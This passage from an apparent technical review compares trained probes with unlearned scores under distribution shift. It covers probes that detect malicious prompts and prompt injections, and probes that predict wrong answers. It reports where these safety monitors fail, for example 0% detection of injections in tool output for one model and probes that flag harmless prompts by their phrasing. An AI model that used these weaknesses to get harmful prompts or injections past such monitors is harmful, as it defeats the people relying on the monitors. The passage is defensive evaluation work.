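In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) disputes the inference that older methods resist drift better. He agrees that the remedy for drift is to fit the source data less closely, but modern methods can do this through regularisation, which limits how far a model can adapt to its training data. With enough regularisation, even a complex method captures only the broad features of the data. Without knowing what the drift will be, Friedman sees no reason to expect one heavily regularised method to withstand it better than another. He also warns that developers usually choose the amount of regularisation by testing on held-out source data, which will lead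 them to choose too little if the target data differ.

The two-cue filter supports Friedman's argument. A common way to regularise discriminant analysis is to add a constant k to every variance, which gives the weights (Σ + kI)⁻¹δ. As k grows, the direction of these weights moves from (0.5, 4) towards (2, 1), the difference of means. More regularisation therefore helps if the clean cue later fails, but hurts if the noisy cue does.

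Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, conceded that the simplicity built into older methods need not be the right amount, but he still held that "simple is better" for somebody who does not know how a problem will change. Somebody who does know, he argued, should model the change or regularise for it. He also suspected that he and Friedman had different problems in mind, since Friedman pointed to science and engineering, where distributions tend to be stable, while Hand pointed to credit scoring and fraud. Spam and malware are much more like fraud. Even so, Hand's narrower claim is a rule of thumb for when the change is unknown, and it depends on gross features usually being the ones that last.

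More recent evidence is mixed. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, assembled eight industrial datasets, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times, and tested models on later data than they had trained on. The methods ranked differently than they did under the usual random split, and many elaborate neural networks lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks. That fits Hand's account. But gradient-boosted trees, which add together many decision trees and are not simple, were one of the two kinds of method that did best. A follow-up, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), found that results on the same datasets also depend on how developers divide the older data between training and validation, so some of a method's apparent fragility may come from how people tune it.

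Fixed rules can preserve information that a model loses in retraining, an advantage that gets little attention in this debate. Stine repeats an example of Hand's in which a lender discovers that people with white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. A few years later the lender's records contain no drivers of white cars, so a model refitted to those records gives car color no weight, and the lender has to rediscover the pattern that a written rule would have preserved. The same could happen to a spam filter that retrains only on the mail it lets through. The lender's rule would no longer help, however, if the poor risks had since switched to cars of another color.

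### What the domain-adaptation bound implies

Learning theory offers a more general way to ask whether fitting less gives better protection. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in the target. Let H be the set of rules that a developer could choose from, such as all linear rules on a given hidden state. Write ε_S(h) for the share of source items that rule h gets wrong and ε_T(h) for the share of target items. With unlimited data, every rule h in H satisfies

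ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The source error ε_S(h) is what training tries to reduce.

The divergence d_HΔH(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between rules in H. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source items and some fraction of target items. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules in H. Developers can estimate it without labels, usually by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. If the classifier can do this easily, the divergence is large.

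The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single rule in H achieves. It is small if some rule in H works well on both the source and the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a large λ as the lack of such a shared rule. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, which the developer usually lacks.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus half the divergence. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

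At first sight the bound favours detectors with less to fit. If H contains fewer rules, there are fewer pairs that could disagree, so the divergence can only shrink or stay the same. But there are also fewer candidates for a rule that works in both places, so λ can only grow or stay the same. Now take the extreme case, in which H contains a single fixed rule. That rule never disagrees with itself, so the divergence is zero, and λ is simply ε_S(h) + ε_T(h). The bound becomes

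ε_T(h) ≤ 2ε_S(h) + ε_T(h),

which is true of any rule whatever and gives no protection at all. Removing the freedom to fit has moved the whole risk into λ, which nobody can measure without target labels.

Another way to compare the two kinds of detector is to let H contain all linear rules, fixed and trained. The bound holds for every member of H however it was chosen, so the divergence and λ are the same for both kinds. Only the source error differs, and it is usually lower for the trained rule. With equal class sizes and a threshold midway between the class averages, the rule on cue 1 gets 31% of source messages wrong and discriminant analysis gets 13% wrong. The bound is therefore tighter for discriminant analysis, even though discriminant analysis does worse than the fixed rule if cue 2 vanishes. The bound limits each detector's worst-case error but does not predict which detector will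 do better.

A companion paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), shows that both the divergence and λ are needed. It constructs a case in which source and target look almost identical. With a hundred items from each, target and source items alternate along a line, starting with a target item. Every source item is labelled 0 and every target item 1. The available rules assign 1 to everything left of some threshold and 0 to the rest. No item appears in both sets, so the right answer for a given input never changes. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal numbers of both, so half the divergence is only 0.01. Yet λ is 0.99, and a rule that is perfect on the source gets at least 99% of the target wrong.

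They also prove that no learning method can guarantee success from source labels and unlabelled target data if only one of the two quantities is known to be small. This holds even when the right answer for each input stays the same. Their definition of a learner includes one that ignores its data and always returns the same rule, so the result also applies to hand-written rules. A developer who expects either kind of detector to keep working needs labelled examples from the target or some independent reason to believe that the detector's cues will still hold there.

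## What it means to resist a shift, and how to measure it

One detector can resist a shift better than another in at least four senses. Its performance may fall less, it may perform better on the new data, its threshold may still give the intended rate of false alarms, or its worst result across several new datasets may be better. The common claim about unlearned detectors is about the first sense, but people choosing a detector usually care more about the other three.

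### Four senses that can disagree

Suppose somebody tests a trained probe and a fixed rule on source data and on three new datasets, with these invented results:

| | Trained probe | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, source | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, new dataset A | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, new dataset B | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| AUROC, new dataset C | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, average of A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.68 |
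| False alarms on new data, threshold set for 1% | 1% | 9% |

The rule's score falls by 0.02 on average and the probe's by 0.15, but the probe still ranks the new data better overall. The rule's worst result is better than the probe's because the probe does badly on dataset C.

The last row reflects a separate problem. Suppose the new messages are shorter, and this raises all the rule's scores by one standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate messages now flags about 9% of them, if their scores follow a normal distribution.

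A small fall in AUROC doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any data and so shows no fall at all. The worst case matters most against an adaptive adversary, who can look for more items like those in dataset C, but it depends heavily on which datasets the tester happened to include.

### Effective robustness in image recognition

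Researchers in image recognition had the same difficulty in separating how much accuracy a model loses from how accurate it is. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They give the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 percentage points while the first has lost 5.

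They found that accuracy on ImageNet usually predicts accuracy on shifted photographs closely. They therefore fitted a line to 78 standard models, after converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Write acc₁ for a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The model's effective robustness is

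ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose the line lowers the log-odds by 0.8. It then predicts 64% accuracy on the new photographs for the model that started at 80%, and 80% for the one that started at 90%. The first model's effective robustness is about +11 percentage points and the second's is about −4, even though the second is more accurate on the new photographs.

To track the level of accuracy under the shift as well, Taori and colleagues define relative robustness, which is how much that accuracy changes when a model is modified. The two measures can have opposite signs. Models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but for a common type of network, that training lowered accuracy under the shift by an average of 8.5 points.

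The closest parallel to comparing unlearned and trained detectors came a year later, with OpenAI's model CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP can classify photographs zero-shot by embedding each photograph and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", then choosing the class whose phrase embedding is nearest to the photograph's. In detector terms, this is an unlearned reference method on top of a learned embedding.

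*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven shifted collections. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the same embeddings, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. The fitted classifier gained accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's procedure for collecting photographs, but lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions.

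Retraining the whole network had a larger effect. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) gives these figures for one version of CLIP:

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted collections | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 48.7% | 31.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

Here the unlearned method has the smaller fall in accuracy, the higher average and the better worst case, though the fine-tuned model was more accurate on one of the five. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found that averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks gave better average accuracy under shift than either network alone.

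### What later work changed

The early explanation for zero-shot models' robustness was that they can't pick up patterns peculiar to a dataset they never trained on. Later work mostly attributes the robustness to CLIP's training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set as the cause, since changing only the size left effective robustness the same. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that zero-shot models trained only on ImageNet photographs with captions were not robust, even though they had not been fitted to the classification task. Models with broader training kept significant robustness even after fine-tuning.

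*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) tested this with renditions, such as drawings and paintings. One CLIP model was trained on 57 million natural photographs, and another on 57 million images sampled at random from the web, including renditions. On tests containing only renditions, the model trained on photographs got 17.8% right and the other got 39.6%. On natural photographs, the model trained on photographs did slightly better. CLIP's apparent skill with an unfamiliar style therefore came largely from having seen that style before. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more varied training images also help, but that models trained on them still do worse than models that have seen images similar to the test images.

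Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as the ordinary one. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. Most of the difference disappeared when Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on both ordinary tests. For CLIP models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that zero-shot CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models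 under shifts other than natural ones.

None of this changes the raw accuracies. On the same embeddings, fitting to ImageNet slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted collections. But it is much less clear that CLIP did well because nobody had fitted it to the task. On handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, zero-shot CLIP was 88% accurate, worse than a logistic regression on raw pixels. Detectors built on language models raise the same problem, since a dataset that wasn't used to build the detector can still resemble the language model's training data.

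### Leaving out a whole dataset

A test can at least use data that the detector's weights were not fitted to. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for probes that detect malicious prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as an email.

Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only harmless text, such as emails from the company Enron, and six contained both. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's hidden state at the end of the user's message. The main probe was a logistic regression on these hidden states.

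Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into five parts. It trains a probe on four parts, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every prompt has a score. Nearly every test prompt then has relatives from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data differently:

1. Set aside one dataset, such as the Enron emails.
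2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use it to score the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat for each of the 17 datasets.
5. Pool all the scores and compute a single AUROC.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. The pooled figures combine datasets with very different results. With Llama, accuracy on a set of attempts to extract a password was 99.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that set, but 79.4% when it had not. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On a set of injections in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with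 the smallest Qwen model.

Pooling also mixes scores from 17 different probes. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe ranks its own dataset well. Computing AUROC separately for each dataset avoids this, but a dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) instead ranks each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared set of harmless prompts and reports the datasets separately.

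### Shortcuts did not explain the gap

Trained probes may be relying on shortcuts. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from Llama's hidden states 89% of the time, and for 11 of the 17 datasets, the dataset alone determines the label.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Fomin trained a probe on these features and took the 50 with the largest weights. Fomin then retrained the probe with each dataset left out in turn and compared the new weights with the originals. For 14 of the 50 features, leaving out one of the datasets cut the weight by at least half or reversed its sign, so those features looked like shortcuts.

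Removing all 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and David and Fomin later made the stronger claim that these shortcuts do not causally account for it. This weakens the simplest argument against fitted weights, which blames a few bad cues. Cues spread thinly over many features could still be responsible.

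Another experiment by Fomin suggests such cues would be hard to remove. Deleting the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02, so information about the dataset seems to overlap with information about malice. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tried gained only 0.7 points.

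The gap also can't be used to compare a probe with a fixed rule. A regular expression gives each prompt the same score whichever dataset the tester leaves out, so its gap is zero even if it never detects anything. The comparison has to use each detector's level of performance on the left-out data.

Fomin made two comparisons of that kind with simpler methods. One measures a hidden state's distance from each class's average, adjusted for covariance. Fomin calls it training-free, but it counts as trained here, as does difference of means. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, against 81.8% for logistic regression. It raised fewer false alarms than logistic regression on all five harmless datasets, but it caught only 34% of the injections in one email dataset, compared with 71% for logistic regression. Some of that difference may come from where the threshold fell.

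The other comparison was with a method that really is unlearned, which is to ask Llama whether a prompt is safe. At a false positive rate of 4.4%, Llama caught 86% of harmful requests and the probe caught 67%. For injections hidden in emails and other documents, Llama caught 7% and the probe caught 65%. Llama's results varied greatly with the wording of its instructions, so choosing that wording is also a form of tuning.

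### Three errors that tilt the comparison

Duplicates are one source of bias. A detector that stores examples will recognise an exact copy of one of them with certainty. If it catches 40% of new spam, but a tenth of the spam in the test duplicates its stored examples, its measured TPR will be 46%. A probe can also benefit from duplicates, while a rule not based on the data gains nothing. Leaving out a dataset does not solve this, because copies of its examples may remain in other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Removing near-copies also solves only part of the problem. In the image data that Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions after earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images.

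A tester can also set the threshold using the target's labels, which hides the failure of a threshold that no longer fits and favours whichever detector's scores have drifted most. Fomin's best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and no developer could have known them in advance. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark of detectors for machine-written text because it refitted the threshold in every condition, which hid any increase in false alarms. They set their own thresholds on half of the unaltered human texts, aiming for 1% false alarms, and got 1.1% and 0.9% on the other half in their two collections.

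Their main concern is a third error, rewording only the positive examples. Let S(M) and S(H) be a detector's scores for machine-written and human-written texts, and let Mₐ and Hₐ be the same texts after some alteration a. Most studies report a one-sided figure, which compares altered machine text with untouched human text:

AUROC₁ = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ)).

Shill and Nandi also compute a two-sided figure, in which both classes have undergone the alteration:

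AUROC₂ = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

The difference can be very large. One alteration inserts zero-width characters, which are invisible to readers but change the tokens a model receives. The table shows its effect on two unlearned scores and two trained classifiers.

| Detector | Unaltered | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability (unlearned) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Binoculars (unlearned) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
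| RADAR (trained) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

Neither average log probability nor the RoBERTa classifier can do much to separate altered machine text from altered human text. The one-sided column alone doesn't show this, since in that column log probability appears to survive the alteration perfectly while the classifier appears to collapse. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms on clean text, the log probability score flagged 98% of the altered human texts, because it had become a detector of zero-width characters.

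Across both collections, Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of them, but none showed a significant gain in the two-sided figure. A one-sided test can still reveal a weakness if it includes metrics other than AUROC. For example, after the machine texts were automatically paraphrased, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94, but its TPR at a threshold set for 1% false alarms fell from 74% to 68%.

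One-sided figures are still useful when only evaders would make the change. They are misleading for ordinary rewording, because honest writers also use grammar checkers and paraphrasing tools.

### A test that treats both kinds alike

A fair comparison between an unlearned detector and a trained one could go as follows:

1. Give both developers the same labelled source data. The developer of the unlearned detector may use it to choose a rule, the direction of a score or a threshold, and should report how many options they tried. Where possible, build both detectors on the same hidden states or embeddings, so that only the scoring differs.
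2. Leave out whole datasets, one at a time. Neither developer may use the left-out dataset for anything, including stored examples, the choice of layer or the wording of a prompt. Remove copies and near-copies of its items from the source data.
3. Set each threshold for 1% false alarms on half of the source negatives, check it on the other half, and then freeze it. If one detector later gets a new threshold or fresh training data, offer the other developer the same data.
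4. Apply ordinary rewording to positives and negatives alike. To test an adaptive adversary, let the attacker work on each detector separately, with the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of how it works.
5. For every dataset, report the AUROC before and after the shift, and the TPR and actual FPR at the frozen threshold. Include the worst dataset as well as the average.
6. Estimate uncertainty across datasets as well as across items. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for Llama's pooled AUROC runs only from 0.911 to 0.915, because it reflects the large number of prompts. It doesn't show how much the result would change with a different choice of 17 datasets.

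## Hidden-state probes against simpler scores on new data

A language model's hidden states contain clues to whether the answer it has just given is wrong. The probability that the model assigned to the answer is a much simpler clue. Both come from the same run of the model, but only the probe has to learn from examples of right and wrong answers, so this task allows a direct comparison of trained and unlearned detectors. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for it in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Earlier papers had reached conflicting conclusions about how well such probes cope with new data, and their tests were hard to compare. Of the 13 papers Stacey and colleagues surveyed that included tests on any new data, six had no strong untrained score for comparison.

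### Predicting wrong answers at five distances

The untrained score is sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.36. A low value suggests the answer may be wrong.

The main probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden states at the model's middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Every probe trained on 1,800 examples, but their source varied. For a test on SciQ, a set of science questions, the five options were:

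1. SciQ itself.
2. Nine other datasets of questions and summaries, with 200 examples from each, which makes this a leave-one-dataset-out test.
3. One other question-answering dataset.
4. Three datasets for a different task, summarisation.
5. One summarisation dataset.

The set of tests, called ProbeDrift, repeats this for three datasets with short answers (two words on average) and three with longer answers (about 38 words on average).

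An answer can be partly right, so the labels are not simply right or wrong. A separate model, AlignScore, compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a correctness between 0 and 1. AUROC needs two classes, so Stacey and colleagues used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. Suppose a user discards answers one at a time, starting with the one the detector trusts least, and after each step works out the average correctness of the answers that remain. With a good detector, this average climbs quickly. The PRR compares the area A under the resulting curve with the areas for random and for perfect rejection:

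PRR = (A_detector − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

For example, a detector might discard four answers, two fully right and two fully wrong, in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. With none, one, two and three answers discarded, the average correctness of the rest is 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00. The mean of these is 0.667, which approximates the area under the rejection curve. Perfect rejection gives 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.792, and random rejection averages 0.50. The PRR is the detector's gain over random rejection divided by the gain from perfect rejection, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The same ordering has an AUROC of 0.75. A PRR of 0 is chance performance, and a negative PRR is worse than chance.

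### Why the untrained score never falls

The table gives the PRR on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets in each row.

| | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short answers: middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
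| Short answers: last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Long answers: sequence probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Long answers: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The columns differ only in the probes' training data. Sequence probability isn't trained, so it gets the same result in every column, as a regular expression would in a leave-one-dataset-out test. Its flat rows therefore don't show that it is robust.

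On the same short-answer questions, a probe trained on other data did worse than an untrained score on all three datasets and at all four distances. The gap was small in places, with the probe reaching 0.57 against 0.58 on SciQ. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, sequence probability beat the middle-layer probe by 0.64 to 0.58, even when the probe had been trained on the test dataset. Stacey and colleagues tried eleven trained or partly trained detectors on the two models. Only one ever beat sequence probability on short answers from new data, by 0.59 to 0.57 at the nearest distance.

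They chose sequence probability from several untrained scores because it did best on these short-answer datasets, and choosing a score on the test data inflates its result. The choice hardly matters here, though, because even the worst untrained score averaged 0.45 on Llama, about level with the middle-layer probe trained on nine other datasets and well above that probe at the three larger distances. The probes' results may also be inflated, since each comes from a single training run. In a smaller version of the test, the middle-layer probe trained on another task scored 0.30 on one run but averaged 0.22 over five.

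Sequence probability is unlearned, but it still loses nearly all its value when the test data shifts from short answers to long ones. On Llama, its PRR was 0.69 on trivia questions, 0.58 on SciQ and 0.45 on questions asked in conversation. It was −0.13 and 0.10 on two news summary datasets, and −0.01 on long answers to biomedical questions.

Length is one plausible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.12 and one of 40 tokens has 0.015, so a longer answer looks less trustworthy whether or not it is right. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens, yet it reached only 0.03 on long answers. The best untrained scores, which measure how well several sampled answers agree, reached 0.10.

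The correctness labels are also less reliable for long answers. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand, and AlignScore's rankings of the pairs agreed with these judgements at 0.84 on SciQ but only 0.32 on one set of news summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-5 supplied the labels for both training and testing on the biomedical questions, the middle-layer probe scored 0.69 when trained on those questions, 0.31 when trained on nine other datasets and 0.46 when trained on a different task. These losses are large, but much smaller than the near-total collapse in the table. The long-answer rows are therefore weaker evidence about both kinds of detector than the short-answer rows.

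### Falling back on the untrained score

Since the probe is better at home and sequence probability is better elsewhere, a developer might try to use each where it works. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off method does this without labels from the new data. It measures how far an item's hidden state lies from the training examples, adjusting for covariance, and finds roughly what share R of the training examples lie closer in than the new item. After converting both scores to ranks, it combines them with these weights:

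- If R is at most 0.5, sequence probability gets a weight of R + 0.5 and the probe gets the rest.
- If R is above 0.5, sequence probability gets all the weight.

An item that lies farther out than only 10% of the training examples gets 60% of its score from sequence probability and 40% from the probe. The method relies heavily on the untrained score even for new items from the training dataset. If those items were spread out like the training examples, sequence probability would get seven-eighths of the weight on average.

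On Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 in distribution, better than either part alone, and 0.61 when the probe had trained on nine other datasets. At the three larger distribution shifts it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, so the probe added nothing measurable. One earlier hybrid did the reverse, using sequence probability for familiar items and bringing in a trained score for unfamiliar ones. Versions of that design scored 0.58 and 0.61 in distribution but fell below zero after training on one dataset of the same task.

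Backing off from the probe to an untrained score helps only if the untrained score works. On long answers, where sequence probability is useless, combining it with the probe cut Llama's in-distribution score from 0.32 to 0.20 and Gemma's from 0.32 to 0.03. A developer needs labels to find out whether the untrained score works for an item, because the distance only measures how far that item is from the probe's training data.

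### Medical facts in four writing styles

ProbeDrift changes the subject, the task and the wording at once. In the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, a language model rewrote 500 exam facts so that mainly the writing style changed. Each fact was written as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and an informal message, with a right and a wrong answer in each style. In the clinical note, for example, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" The study trained a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means detector on the textbook versions.

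| Style | Logistic regression, AUROC | Difference of means, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Patient's question | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Clinical note | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Informal message | 0.70 | 0.69 |

These are averages over four language models. Outside the textbook row, they include reworded versions of facts that the detectors had trained on. On facts that neither detector had trained on, difference of means led logistic regression by 0.07 on clinical notes and was ahead on all four models. Notes are the style furthest from textbook prose, so the argument for fitting less predicts this lead. However, logistic regression did slightly better on the other three styles.

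Logistic regression may have done worse on notes because its penalty on large weights was too light. Mishra and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty tied it too closely to textbook prose, but this seems less likely. When the classes are the same size, a heavier penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, much as adding a constant to every variance did in the two-cue filter. With 800 training examples and between 2,304 and 4,096 weights, depending on the model, their probe may have needed a heavier penalty.

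The linear probes in ProbeDrift show the same pattern. With 1,800 examples and more than 3,000 weights, an exact least-squares solution can reproduce the training labels. Such a probe had a PRR of 0.39 when trained and tested on the same task, and 0.05 when trained on a different task. A penalty on large weights raised these to 0.44 and 0.11. Fitting the weights gradually, by gradient descent, gave 0.52 and 0.26, about as good as the neural network. Limiting the fit improved results on new data, as Friedman argued it should, but it also improved them on the training task.

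The logistic probe's loss across writing styles is also larger than the headline figure. Its AUROC on unseen facts fell by an average of 0.160 outside textbook prose when the researchers chose the layer on textbook facts alone, and by 0.095 when they chose the best layer for each style, which requires labels in that style. Thresholds transferred even less well. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff on the probe's output was 0.64 for textbook prose, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for informal messages.

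### Asking the model directly

Mishra and colleagues also tested three scores that are not trained on medical labels. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are as it generates a reply. Self-consistency is the share of three randomly sampled replies that agree with the model's most likely one. To compute P(True), they ask the model whether the answer is medically correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table shows the average AUROC over the four styles.

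| Language model | Trained probe | P(True) | Self-consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The probe beat self-consistency by 6 to 11 points and entropy by 13 to 31, which is good evidence that an unlearned score isn't necessarily safer when the wording changes. But the probe's lead over P(True) was small on the two smaller models and disappeared on the two larger ones. On clinical notes, P(True) beat the probe on all four models. Its performance also dropped less on unseen facts outside textbook prose, by 0.063 compared with 0.095 for the probe.

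The probe's scores may also be inflated by answer length. The language model that rewrote the facts tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a rule that only counted words reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on unseen facts. The probe could have learned this cue from its labels, whereas P(True) had no labels to learn from. On the exam's original answers, counting words scored only 0.52, and a probe trained and tested on those answers averaged 0.65.

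P(True) held up much better than entropy, which also needs no labels, so having no fitted weights can't explain its success.

### The information survives, but the direction does not

A probe may fail on new data because the hidden states no longer contain the information it needs, or because that information lies in a different direction from the one the probe learned. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked on each dataset when trained on that dataset, so the relationship between correctness and the hidden states had changed. Using four times as many examples from the old sources helped little, raising the middle-layer probe's PRR from 0.36 to 0.40 after training on nine other datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on a different task.

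In the medical study, the logistic probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.56 on MedMCQA, another medical exam, but by only 0.12 on a third set of exam questions. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of the first exam didn't help when the answers were left unchanged. When the rewriting model also reworded the answers, the probe scored 0.73. The probe had been trained on answers from that same model, so it may have relied partly on patterns in the model's answers, such as correct ones being longer.

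In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless instructions, using one collection of each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections. On two unseen collections that contained only malicious prompts, they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts, depending on the language model and the training data.

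These detection rates use a fixed threshold, so some of the loss could come from the threshold being wrong for the new data, but not all of it. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of an unseen set of harmless instructions but none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, one of the two unseen collections. It therefore scored about a tenth of the harmless instructions above every HarmBench prompt, and moving the threshold would not change that order.

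To find out what the probes detected, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep their grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the probes flagged 0% to 17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. They also responded to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

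The training data made this mistake easy because each class came from only one collection, so every difference between the two collections, including phrasing, predicted the label perfectly. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets at a time, did much better on the dataset left out, though their performance still dropped considerably.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same language models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection correctly. The models could therefore identify harmful requests with this unlearned method even where the probes' accuracy fell sharply. The result may not hold for other attacks, since Llama missed most of the hidden injections in Fomin's tests. The malicious collections are also public, so the models may have been trained on them or on similar prompts.

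### Choosing where the probe looks

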